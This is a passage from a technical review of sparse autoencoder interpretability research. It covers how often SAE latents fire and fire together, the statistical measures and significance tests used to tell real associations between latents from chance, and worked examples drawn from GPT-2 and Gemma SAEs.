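The 3/N limit and the Good–Turing estimate both assume independent tokens, but neighbouring tokens share a context and often a subject. A latent for legal language that fires on one token of a contract will probably fire on many others, and the latents that co-occur with it may too, so fifty joint firings in one contract are closer to one independent observation than to fifty.

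Suppose a pair's joint firings come in independent bursts averaging b tokens. N tokens then contain about Np/b bursts on average, so the 95 per cent limit becomes 3b/N. With bursts of 20 tokens, a pair's absence from 35 million tokens shows only that the two latents fire together less than about once per 580,000 tokens, instead of once per 12 million.

A safer approach is to treat whole sequences or documents as the independent units. Levinson cut his text into sequences of 128 tokens, so 35 million tokens make about 273,000 sequences. If a pair is absent from all of them, it occurs in fewer than about one sequence in 91,000. That limit is slightly too low when several sequences come from the same document.

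Bursts make the Good–Turing estimate too low for fresh text. A pair that fires together 20 times in its first document is never counted in f₁, the number of pairs seen exactly once. If every pair arrived in a burst, f₁ would be zero even though each new document still brought new pairs. To correct for this, one can count the pairs that occur in exactly one document and divide by the number of documents, which estimates the number of new pairs in the next document. One can also sample a single token from each of many documents, but this requires running the model over a lot of text that doesn't enter the counts.

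A change in the type of text is a more serious problem, because no correction to N can fix it. Levinson counted pairs on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, while Balcells and colleagues used the Pile. Every rate pᵢⱼ depends on the corpus as well as the SAE. For example, two latents might fire together on one token in 1,000 of Java code and nowhere else. If Java makes up one token in 100,000 of a web corpus, 35 million tokens contain 350 tokens of Java, and the pair has a 70 per cent chance of never appearing even if those tokens are independent. The 3/N limit correctly implies that the pair is rare on the web, but a programmer who gives the model a Java file of 10,000 tokens should expect about ten joint firings.

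The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way. It may correctly predict that further web pages will add almost no new pairs, while the first file of source code can add thousands. A corpus can support the claim that two latents never fire together in a model's actual use only if it contains enough of each kind of text in which they might. A large total number of tokens does not guarantee this.

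## Uneven firing frequencies and where joint firings pile up

If two latents fire independently, the share of tokens on which both fire is the product of their firing frequencies. If all the latents in a dictionary fire independently and the common ones fire 1,000 times as often as the rare ones, pairs of common latents fire together a million times as often as pairs of rare ones. Much of the pattern in a table of pair counts therefore depends on how firing frequencies are distributed.

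### The measured spread

Gao and colleagues plotted histograms of latents by the logarithm of their firing frequency over 15 million tokens. The histograms were roughly bell-shaped, so the frequencies are approximately log-normal. The peak moves to lower frequencies as the dictionary size n grows at a fixed k. This is partly arithmetic, since the mean frequency is k/n. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the same point about its own results, since N examples supply at most N × k firings, however many latents share them. In its data, wider SAEs have about as many broad, frequent latents as narrower SAEs do, plus a longer tail of rare, specific latents.

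The other common plot sorts latents from most to least frequent and shows frequency against rank, with both axes logarithmic. A power law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, appears as a straight line with slope −α. When α is 1 this is Zipf's law, which linguists know from word counts. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a shifted version to the public SAEs of Gao and colleagues:

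frequency of latent i ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

The shift β flattens the top of the curve and hardly matters at high ranks. For SAEs on GPT-2 small, α was about 1.0 and β was about 6.8. The fit had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fire much less often than the curve predicts.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted unshifted power laws to three TopK SAEs for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. The exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20. The fits were weaker, with an R² of 0.868 to 0.887, and the rarest latents again fell well below the fitted line. The small sample of 100,000 tokens probably doesn't explain this shortfall, because in the smallest SAE, with an L0 of 64, a power law with an exponent in this range predicts that even the rarest latent would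 fire about 30 to 60 times.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured flatter curves in Gemma Scope SAEs, with an exponent of 0.74 for 16,000 latents and 0.57 for 32,000. They fitted only ranks 100 to 10,000, which leaves out the most frequent latents and, in the larger SAE, about two thirds of the dictionary.

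A high R² is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks, because sorting guarantees that frequency falls with rank, and many smooth falling curves would score well. The power law and the log-normal differ most among rare latents. Under Zipf's law, each tenfold-lower band of frequencies holds ten times as many latents as the band above it, until the dictionary runs out. Under a log-normal, the number per band rises, peaks and then falls, so the line on the rank plot bends downward at the end. Ayonrinde found that bend, as did Peter and Søgaard. A log-normal therefore seems to describe a whole dictionary better, while a shifted power law describes the middle very well. Some of the bend may come from latents that training failed to put to use, though, so the model's own features may not follow the same distribution.

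### Power laws as assumptions

Several papers assume a power law instead of measuring one. Michaud and colleagues studied how an SAE divides its latents among the features in a model's activations. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), where α is positive, so the exponent is always above 1. With an assumed exponent of 1.5, their simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovers only 3 million features.

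Michaud and colleagues measured exponents below 1. They write that these would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one to one, but by their own formula an exponent of 0.74 gives an α of −0.26, which is outside the range the model allows. The measured latents therefore do not follow the assumed law. The law may still hold for features, because the frequencies of latents and features can differ, for which the paper gives three reasons. A specific latent can take over some of the firings of a general one, a latent can stand for a combination of features, and many latents can divide up one feature. The paper illustrates the third with points on a circle, where an SAE with 24 latents gives each a small arc. Similarly, a feature present on 24 per cent of tokens could become 24 latents that each fire on about 1 per cent.

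Researchers who test SAEs on artificial data also have to choose a firing-frequency curve. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.5, a top frequency of 0.4 and a floor of 0.0005. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAEs should find the same latents each time they are trained, includes a test with an exponent of 1.0. These values are design choices and don't measure how often latents fire in a language model.

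Ayonrinde builds Zipf's law into the SAE. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent has a quota of tokens per batch and fires on the tokens that match it best. Quotas that follow the fitted Zipf curve preserved the language model's performance better than equal quotas, by more than 10 per cent on the measure Ayonrinde used. This is good evidence that features occur at uneven frequencies, but it doesn't favour Zipf over a log-normal, since equal quotas were the only alternative tested. Measuring firing frequencies in such an SAE wouldn't help decide between the two, because it would only recover the quotas.

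### Latents that rarely or never fire

Some very large dictionaries consist mostly of dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

Ayonrinde adds a category of "dying" latents, which are in the least frequent quarter of the dictionary and fire less than 60 per cent as often as the fitted curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that a latent that seldom fires gets few training updates, so it stays less useful and fires even less. Frequencies drop away from the Zipf curve at around rank 3,000 at the start of training, but only at around rank 24,000 by the end. The shape of the curve therefore depends on training as well as on the language model.

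Rare latents are also harder to reproduce. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed and finds that latents without a counterpart in other runs fire less often on average. *Position* reports the same tendency on its artificial data. A list of rare pairs from one SAE may therefore be partly specific to that training run.

### Dense latents

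Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest ones in several SAEs for GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same few. The most frequent fires on about 40 per cent of tokens and is more active later in a passage. The next fires on about 35 per cent and is more active early on. Another, at about 30 per cent, responds to the first token, and one at about 20 per cent responds to repetitive text, such as series of dates or chess moves.

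Some SAEs have much denser latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most frequent latent of the median BatchTopK SAE fires on about 75 per cent of inputs. Across families of SAEs, typically 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of latents fire more than 90 per cent of the time, which is about three to seven in a dictionary of 16,384. The highest share is 10.18 per cent, in a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model. Labels for such latents can be badly wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent that is labelled as references to climate change but fires on over 96 per cent of tokens.

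In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) identified six kinds of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, based on what they encode.

| Kind | What the latents track | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage | rank correlation above 0.4 in size with that distance |
| Meaningful word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | part of speech predicts firing fairly well in early layers |
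| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs from text to text | strengthening the latent steers the model's output toward that topic |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | removing some of them changes how uncertain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter |
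| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | close alignment with that direction |

The context-binding latents are the most unusual, because a single label can't describe them. Sun and colleagues steered the model with them and used another language model to judge which of two opposed latents the resulting text resembled. The share of cases judged unclear was 2 to 5 per cent when the judge was given examples of the latents from the same passage, and 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other passages.

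In layer 25, near the end of the model, 40 per cent of the dense latents are nullspace latents and 20 per cent are alphabet latents. There are 21 of these alphabet latents, so the layer has about 105 dense latents out of some 16,000. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Whether dense latents come from the model or from training

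A dense latent might reflect something the language model constantly represents, or it might be a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that weren't dense. The SAE trained without the dense directions learned far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in training and did not fall afterwards.

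If training produced dense latents regardless of its input, new ones should have appeared in the retrained SAE, so the result is strong evidence that something in the activations gives rise to them. It is weaker evidence that each dense latent matches a feature of the model. The similarly titled workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents span the same space across seeds, but the individual latents differ. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense latents fire together so often that many different mixtures of the same directions reconstruct the activations equally well. Retraining the SAE may therefore change the joint firings of two particular dense latents, even though the model hasn't changed.

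A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about a training penalty that discourages dense latents, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a space the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could produce neater labels but a worse description of the model.

Many dense latents come in pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how nearly opposite its closest partner was in both the encoder and the decoder, with a maximum score of 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. They attribute the pairs to the fact that an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative.

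Gao and colleagues had seen opposed pairs in GPT-2 small and guessed that they were a training failure, in which one latent cancels out spurious activations of the other. One latent can cancel another only if both fire on the same token, but the workshop paper reports that most dense latents have an opposed partner with which they never co-occur. This fits the explanation that each pair represents two ends of one line and is hard to reconcile with cancellation, at least in the SAEs the paper examined.

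### The concentration rule

A few frequent latents can account for a large share of all joint firings. Let pᵢ be the firing frequency of latent i. These frequencies sum to the mean L0, m. If latents fire independently, latents i and j fire together on a fraction pᵢpⱼ of tokens. Summing these products over all ordered pairs (i, j), including i = j, gives m².

Now take a set of latents that makes up a share s of all firings. Its frequencies add up to sm, so the products within the set add up to (sm)² = s²m². Dividing by the total gives the share of joint firings that fall inside the set:

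share inside the set = s²

The other latents make up 1 − s of firings, so (1 − s)² of joint firings involve no member of the set. The rest involve at least one:

share touching the set = 1 − (1 − s)²

These sums wrongly include each latent paired with itself, but the error is tiny unless a handful of latents dominate the dictionary.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical dictionary with 16,384 latents, a mean L0 of 64 and frequencies proportional to 1/(i + 23.5), latent i fires on a share 9.8/(i + 23.5) of tokens, because the frequencies must add up to 64. The most frequent latent fires on 40 per cent of tokens, like the densest latent in GPT-2 small, and 74 latents are dense.

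The example needs the shift because a latent can fire at most once per token, and a plain 1/i law would break that limit. The sum of 1/i over 16,384 latents is about 10.3, so for a mean L0 of 64 the top latent would have to fire 64/10.3 = 6.2 times per token, and each of the top six would have to fire more than once. A plain 1/i law works in this dictionary only if the mean L0 is below about 10.3. Even Ayonrinde's shift of 6.8, which comes from other SAEs, would put the top frequency here slightly above one.

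The top 1 per cent of this dictionary is 164 latents, which account for about 31 per cent of all firings. By the rule, even without any association between latents, about 53 per cent of joint firings involve at least one of these 164, and about 10 per cent are between two of them. That 10 per cent falls on 13,366 pairs, one in 10,000 of all possible pairs.

The next table applies the rule to other curves. The rows with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 extend the Gemma Scope slopes to the whole dictionary, although Michaud and colleagues measured them over only part of it. The last row uses Ayonrinde's fitted values.

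| Frequencies proportional to | Latents | Top 1%: share of firings | Joint firings among them | Joint firings involving them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a constant | any large number | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1/i^0.57 | 32,768 | 13% | 2% | 24% |
| 1/i^0.74 | 16,384 | 25% | 6% | 44% |
| 1/(i + 23.5) | 16,384 | 31% | 10% | 53% |
| 1/(i + 6.8) | 32,768 | 46% | 21% | 70% |

The estimate of s depends heavily on the most frequent latents, where the fits are least certain. Anyone with the actual firing counts can calculate s directly, without the fitted curve.

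### When latents are not independent

In a plain TopK SAE, the share of joint firings inside the set and the share touching it must add up to 2s, or about 63 per cent in the example, even though real latents are not independent. This is because every firing takes part in k − 1 joint firings, one with each of the other active latents. A joint firing inside the set involves two firings by members, while one with an outsider involves only one.

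The share of joint firings in which both latents belong to the top 1 per cent also has a minimum. On average, about 20 of the 64 active latents belong to this group. As with pairs per token in general, the mean number of pairs among them is lowest when that number is the same on every token. The minimum is about 194 of the 2,016 pairs, or 9.6 per cent, and the share under independence is already close to it. If frequent latents tend to fire on the same tokens, a larger share of joint firings is between two frequent latents, and a smaller share includes at least one.

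Opposed pairs barely affect this. If the 164 latents were 82 opposed pairs whose members never fired together, joint firings among them would fall by only about 1 per cent, because each latent would still fire with the other 162.

### Why rare pairs take so long to appear

Because joint firings pile up on frequent pairs, fewer are left to reveal new pairs. In the example, two latents of medium frequency fire together by chance about once in 700,000 tokens, and the two rarest about once in 2.8 million. If all 16,384 latents fired equally often, every pair would fire together by chance about once in 65,000 tokens. Putting these rates into the growth curve for distinct pairs gives the following.

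| Tokens | Pairs seen, equal frequencies | Pairs seen, frequencies proportional to 1/(i + 23.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 78% | 30% |
| 1 million | all but about 30 pairs | 79% |
| 10 million | all | 99.9% |

After a million tokens, about 28 million pairs of latents in the uneven dictionary have still not fired together. A real dictionary would probably take even longer to cover its pairs, because its rarest latents fire less often than a power law predicts.

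Related latents fire together sooner than unrelated ones. If two rare latents respond to the same uncommon phrase, they fire together nearly every time it appears. The first joint firings among very rare latents should therefore come disproportionately from related pairs, whereas two dense latents can be expected to fire together even if they are unrelated.

### Frequency, association and effect

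The two most frequent latents in the example are unrelated by construction, but they fire on 40 and 38 per cent of tokens, so they fire together on about 15 per cent. That makes 5.4 million joint firings in 35 million tokens. Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000, always together, would have only 3,500 joint firings in the same corpus, though chance would produce less than one. Ranking by raw count would put the unrelated pair far above the perfectly associated one, which is why measures of association correct for frequency.

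A large count doesn't imply a large effect on the model's output either. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, so first tokens are only 1.6 per cent of the text, but their first-token latent fires on about 30 per cent of all tokens. About 95 per cent of its firings must therefore be on other tokens, where its activations are much weaker and look uninterpretable. They suspect that these weak activations are interference from the first-token direction, but a count with a threshold of zero still includes them.

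Dense latents can affect a model's predictions. Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one opposed pair of nullspace latents and found that the model's predictions became more certain, even though such directions hardly affect the next token directly. Most of the change disappeared when they held fixed the step that rescales the activations, so the pair seems to act through that step. Finding this effect took an intervention on the model, because the latents' firing counts would not have revealed it.

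## Telling association from chance

To find out whether two latents are related, researchers compare their number of joint firings with what chance alone would produce.

### The two-by-two table

On any token, latents i and j both fire, only one of them fires, or neither does. Over N tokens, this gives four counts:

| | Latent j fires | Latent j is silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent i fires | a | b | Fᵢ |
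| Latent i is silent | c | d | N − Fᵢ |
| Total | Fⱼ | N − Fⱼ | N |

The matrix of pair counts supplies a, Fᵢ and Fⱼ, and the rest follows by subtraction. For independent latents the two frequencies multiply, so the expected number of joint firings, called the independence baseline, is

E = FᵢFⱼ/N = Npᵢpⱼ

The association is positive if a is above E and negative if it is below. Researchers use several measures of its strength.

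| Measure | Formula | Value at independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard similarity | a/(a + b + c) | depends on frequencies |
| Dice coefficient | 2a/(Fᵢ + Fⱼ) | depends on frequencies |
| Overlap coefficient | a divided by the smaller of Fᵢ and Fⱼ | depends on frequencies |
| Simple matching | (a + d)/N | depends on frequencies |
| Phi coefficient (φ) | (ad − bc)/√(Fᵢ(N − Fᵢ)Fⱼ(N − Fⱼ)) | 0 |
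| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log₂(a/E) | 0 |
| Normalised PMI (NPMI) | log(a/E)/log(N/a) | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | I/√(HᵢHⱼ) | 0 |

Li and colleagues compared the first five measures. Dice always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, because it equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. The numerator of φ, ad − bc, equals N(a − E), so φ is zero exactly when the observed count a equals the baseline E.

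PMI uses only the cell where both latents fire. Mutual information, I, averages the same logarithm of observed over expected across all four cells, weighting each cell by its share of tokens. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) divide I by √(HᵢHⱼ), where H is the entropy of a latent's firing record and measures how unpredictable that record is. Mutual information is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish latents that fire together more often than chance predicts from those that do so less often.

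### Three invented pairs

Suppose we measure three pairs of latents over a corpus of a million tokens. The first pair is two dense latents that fire independently, one on 40 per cent of tokens and the other on 38 per cent. In the second pair, one latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the other on 100,000, and the rarer one fires only where the other is also active. For example, a latent for one court might fire only within text that activates a latent for law. The third pair is two rare latents that each fire on 100 tokens, 90 of which they share.

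| | Two dense latents | Rare latent nested in a common one | Two rare latents nearly always together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint firings observed | 152,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Joint firings expected | 152,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Jaccard | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Dice | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.99998 |
| φ | 0 | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| PMI | 0 | 3.3 | 13.1 |
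| NPMI | 0 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The unrelated dense pair has a much higher Jaccard score than the nested pair, even though the rare latent in the nested pair never fires without the other. The overlap score is 1 for the nested pair but still 0.40 for the dense pair. A latent that fires on every token would have an overlap of 1 with every other latent.

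Simple matching is almost useless for sparse latents because it counts cases where neither latent fires as agreement. The two rare latents in the third pair would still score 0.9998 if they never fired together.

The nested pair's φ is low because φ cannot reach 1 when the frequencies differ. If latent i is the rarer one, the maximum is

√(pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)/(pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)))

which for this pair is 0.095, exactly the value in the table. Ranking by φ therefore favours pairs of similar frequency over pairs in which one latent is a special case of the other. Dividing φ by its maximum removes the limit, but then every perfectly nested pair scores 1, including those that rest on a single joint firing.

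φ also has a lower limit. If two latents each fire on a share p of tokens and never fire together, φ is −p/(1 − p). For two latents of average frequency in Levinson's SAE, which each fire on one token in 320, that is only −0.003. A φ close to zero can therefore mean either that two latents have no association or that they never fire together.

### Why PMI favours rare pairs

PMI can be high even when two latents fire together only once. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on 100 of the million tokens and fire together on one. The expected number of joint firings is 0.01, so their PMI is log₂(100), or 6.6, twice that of the nested pair with its 1,000 joint firings. Their NPMI is 0.33, the same as the nested pair's. Any one such pair has about a 1 per cent chance of firing together, but 10,000 unrelated latents of this frequency form 50 million pairs, so around 500,000 pairs would do so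 by chance.

φ is less vulnerable here, since the coincidence scores only 0.01. But two latents that fire once each, on the same token, have the maximum φ, NPMI and Jaccard. No formula based on these four counts can replace a minimum amount of data.

One remedy is to exclude latents that fire very rarely or very often. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies φ to an SAE for a driving model, using 106,360 driving scenes instead of tokens. It drops 125 of the 384 latents because they fire on fewer than 0.5 per cent of scenes, and one because it fires on more than half. The same lower cutoff would probably remove most latents in a language model dictionary, since even the average latent in Levinson's SAE falls below it. A minimum number of firings transfers better between corpora. The 0.5 per cent cutoff amounts to 532 firings, and a latent in a corpus of 35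 million tokens would reach that number by firing on one token in 66,000.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose NPMI to search for unexpected links between concepts in documents in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared it with conditional occurrence, also known as the overlap coefficient, which is the larger of the two probabilities that one latent is present given the other. More pairs had high conditional occurrence than high NPMI, which made a cutoff for conditional occurrence harder to choose. They also note that conditional occurrence does not control for frequency.

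In one test, the researchers added ten texts with artificial links, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. Searching for pairs of latents with high NPMI but dissimilar labels recovered the artificial links, so NPMI can detect real associations that occur in only a few documents. The researchers also had a language model check whether the concepts were present in the texts. This guards against misleading labels, but it can't rule out coincidence, because two concepts can both be present in the same three documents by chance.

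### Direct and indirect association

Two latents may be associated only because both fire with a third. If one responds to contract clauses and the other to the names of courts, both may fire mostly in legal text without being directly connected. All the measures described so far would show an association.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tries to separate direct from indirect association with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i gets a value sᵢ of 1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of firing is proportional to

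exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs and the second over single latents. The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the association between i and j that remains after controlling for all other latents. In the legal example, couplings to a latent for legal text could explain why the other two fire together, leaving the coupling between them near zero.

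The paper compared five ways of grouping latents from Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. The test is small, since nine latents form only 36 pairs. It also doesn't show that correcting for frequency is necessary, because conditional co-activation did about as well without it.

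### How the SAE shifts the baseline

The independence baseline assumes that one latent's firing leaves the others unaffected. A TopK SAE violates this assumption because a latent can enter the top k only by displacing another.

The overall effect follows from an identity. L0 is the sum of all the latents' yes-or-no firing values on a token. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs, and a latent that fires with frequency pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Therefore

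Σ Cov(i, j) over all ordered pairs = Var(L0) − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The covariance of a pair is the share of tokens on which both latents fire minus pᵢpⱼ, so it is positive when they fire together more often than the baseline. The variance of L0 is the sum of the latents' variances and their covariances, counting each pair in both orders. In the toy corpus of three tokens and six latents, L0 is always 3, so its variance is zero. The latents' frequencies are 1, 2/3 and four times 1/3, so their variances add up to 10/9 and their covariances to −10/9. A plain TopK SAE fixes L0 on any text, so its latents always have a net negative association.

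With equal firing frequencies, the average pair fires together about 1/k less often than the baseline. For k = 64 active latents out of 20,480, the shortfall is 1.6 per cent and the average φ is −0.00005, which is far too small to matter for one pair. The effect is much larger for dense latents. The two densest latents in the hypothetical dictionary from the discussion of firing frequencies fire on 40 and 38 per cent of tokens. If they are otherwise unrelated, a fixed budget of 64 gives them a φ of roughly −0.004. Over 35 million tokens, that would look like clear evidence that the two features tend not to occur together.

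Variation in L0 has the opposite effect. Two latents with unrelated meanings can be positively associated because some tokens activate more latents than others. If Levinson's latents all had the same frequency, their variances would add up to 63.8, so the net association would be positive whenever the standard deviation of L0 exceeded 8. With a standard deviation of 20, the average pair would fire together 8 per cent more often than the baseline.

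Ecologists use the same identity to test whether the species in a habitat tend to occur together. They divide the variance of the number of species per plot by the sum of p(1 − p), a method that *Spatial patterns of plant life-forms along elevation and aridity gradients* credits to Schluter (1984). As *Response of Species Diversity and Stability of Typical Steppe Plant Communities* explains, a ratio above 1 means net positive association and one below 1 means net negative association. A plain TopK SAE always scores 0. With equal frequencies and a standard deviation of 20, Levinson's would score 6.3. The ratio takes little compute for an SAE because it needs no pair counts, but strong positive and negative associations can cancel out.

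### Sampling noise

Even if two latents are independent, their observed co-occurrence count will rarely equal the baseline exactly. If the tokens are also independent of one another, φ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N for N tokens, whatever the two latents' frequencies. That is 0.001 for a million tokens and 0.00017 for 35 million.

The usual rules for judging such deviations also require φ to follow a bell curve, which it does only when the expected count is reasonably large. Two latents with 100 firings each in a million tokens have a φ of −0.0001 if they never coincide and 0.0099 if they coincide once. The second value is about ten standard deviations above zero, which would essentially never happen under a bell curve, but here it happens to one pair in 100. For rare pairs, it is safer to calculate the probability of the count directly, which a Poisson distribution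 with mean E approximates well.

Neighbouring tokens add more noise because they aren't independent. Let rᵢ(h) be the correlation between latent i firing on one token and firing again h tokens later. Dependence multiplies the variance of φ by about

1 + 2 Σ rᵢ(h)rⱼ(h)

where the sum runs over all distances h. If both latents fire in long runs, with correlations of 0.9 at one token, 0.81 at two and so on, the variance is 9.5 times as large and the standard deviation 3.1 times. If either latent fires on scattered tokens, the products are near zero and the noise barely grows, however long the other's runs are.

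A direct check is to split the corpus in half by document, calculate φ in each half and compare the values. Agreement in sign alone is weak evidence, because an effect that is pure noise would have the same sign in both halves about half the time. Bhalla and colleagues require sign agreement in a related analysis of which latents distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

### Hundreds of millions of tests

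Levinson's dictionary has 209.7 million pairs of latents. If none of them were associated, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 10.5 million as associated.

The problem remains when some associations are real. Suppose 1 per cent of the pairs are truly associated and the test detects them all. At the 5 per cent level, the test would flag 2.1 million real pairs and 10.4 million false ones, so 83 per cent of its discoveries would be wrong. At the 0.1 per cent level, 9 per cent would be wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the level from the data. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/M, and counts every pair up to that point as a discovery. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, the expected share of false discoveries is at most q.

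A stricter approach, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false discovery. To keep that chance below 5 per cent across 209.7 million pairs, it requires φ to be at least about 6.3 standard deviations from zero. With 35 million independent tokens, that threshold is a φ of about 0.0011 in either direction, which is still a weak association. In a corpus of this size, a significance test can exclude most coincidences and still leave millions of weak associations, so the researcher has to decide how strong an association must be to matter.

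Keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs avoids setting a significance level, but it doesn't separate real associations from chance. Bhalla and colleagues build a graph from the top 1 per cent of pairs by normalised mutual information. With roughly 65,000 latents, this gives about 21 million links, and the same rule would give as many on randomly shuffled data.

### A shuffling test

A shuffle can produce a baseline that accounts for the SAE's limit on active latents. It should randomise which latents fire together while keeping each latent's firing frequency and each token's L0 the same.

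The researcher picks two tokens and two latents at random. If, of these two tokens, the first latent fires only on the first and the second latent only on the second, the researcher swaps the latents. Otherwise, nothing changes. In the toy corpus, the second token activates latents 1, 2 and 4, and the third activates 1, 5 and 6. Swapping latents 4 and 5 gives 1, 2 and 5 on the second token and 1, 4 and 6 on the third. Each token still has three active latents, and each latent fires as often as before. After many such swaps, the pairings are random, and the researcher counts the pairs again.

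Repeating the process a few hundred times gives a range of chance counts for each pair. A pair whose real count lies well outside this range has an association that neither frequency nor L0 can explain. The method takes a lot of computation, because a corpus of 35 million tokens with an L0 of 64 has 2.24 billion firings to rearrange. A smaller sample of tokens would be more practical for common latents.

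A few hundred shuffles can't give p-values small enough to remain significant after correction for hundreds of millions of tests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing how strongly latents activate in different groups of text. It shuffles the group labels 200 times and records only the largest difference across all latents each time. To count as significant, an observed difference must be large relative to these maxima. For pairs of latents, the same method would record the largest φ in each shuffle. It would need a minimum firing count, because two latents that each fire only once could fire together by chance and set the maximum to 1.

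The exchanges also break up runs of firing, so the shuffled data have less noise than real text. Shifting each latent's entire firing record along the corpus by a random number of sequences preserves its frequency and nearly all of its runs, but not the L0 of each token. A pair that stands out under both shuffles is more convincing than one that stands out under only one. Restricting the exchanges to tokens within the same document tests whether two latents share tokens more often than their presence in the same documents would explain.

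### Measured association in GPT-2 large

Levinson calculated φ for every pair of latents in his GPT-2 large SAE over 35 million tokens and found a mean absolute value of 0.00227. If the latents in each pair were independent, and the tokens were too, noise alone would give √(2/(πN)), or about 0.000135, where N is the number of tokens. The measured value is about 17 times that.

Dependence between tokens narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In the worst case, each latent would stay on or off for an entire 128-token sequence, which would reduce the corpus to 273,000 independent observations and raise the noise level to 0.0015. Real latents fire much less uniformly, so the latents in this SAE are clearly not independent overall.

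Although small, the mean φ of 0.00227 corresponds to 72 per cent more joint firings than the baseline for two latents of average frequency. The mean doesn't describe a typical pair, because about 75.7 per cent of pairs have a negative φ and a long positive tail reaches about 0.13. The median is about −0.0005, which corresponds to 16 per cent fewer joint firings than the baseline for two latents of average frequency.

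Levinson says most pairs are negatively associated "by construction", because a sparse dictionary can't make many pairs positive at once. The identity for L0 supports only a small part of this claim. Even a strict limit of 64 active latents per token would put co-occurrence an average of 1.6 per cent below chance, and his BatchTopK SAE has no strict limit per token. Much of the avoidance probably comes from the text, since latents for source code, recipes and legal language mostly fire in different documents.

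### A penalty on overlapping directions

Levinson measured φ to test a new training method meant to make each latent represent a single concept, since ordinary latents often blend several. He cites an earlier finding that a latent for Einstein could be rebuilt from more general directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

His method trains a second, smaller SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This meta-SAE has 1,800 latents, of which an average of eight are active per column, so it can rebuild a column well only from directions that many columns share. For each column Wᵢ and its reconstruction Ŵᵢ, the decomposability penalty is

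exp(−‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖²/σ²)

Each latent's penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs its direction perfectly and close to 0 when the reconstruction is poor. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty over all latents, multiplied by a strength λ₂, so training pushes latents toward directions that the meta-SAE cannot reconstruct. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE.

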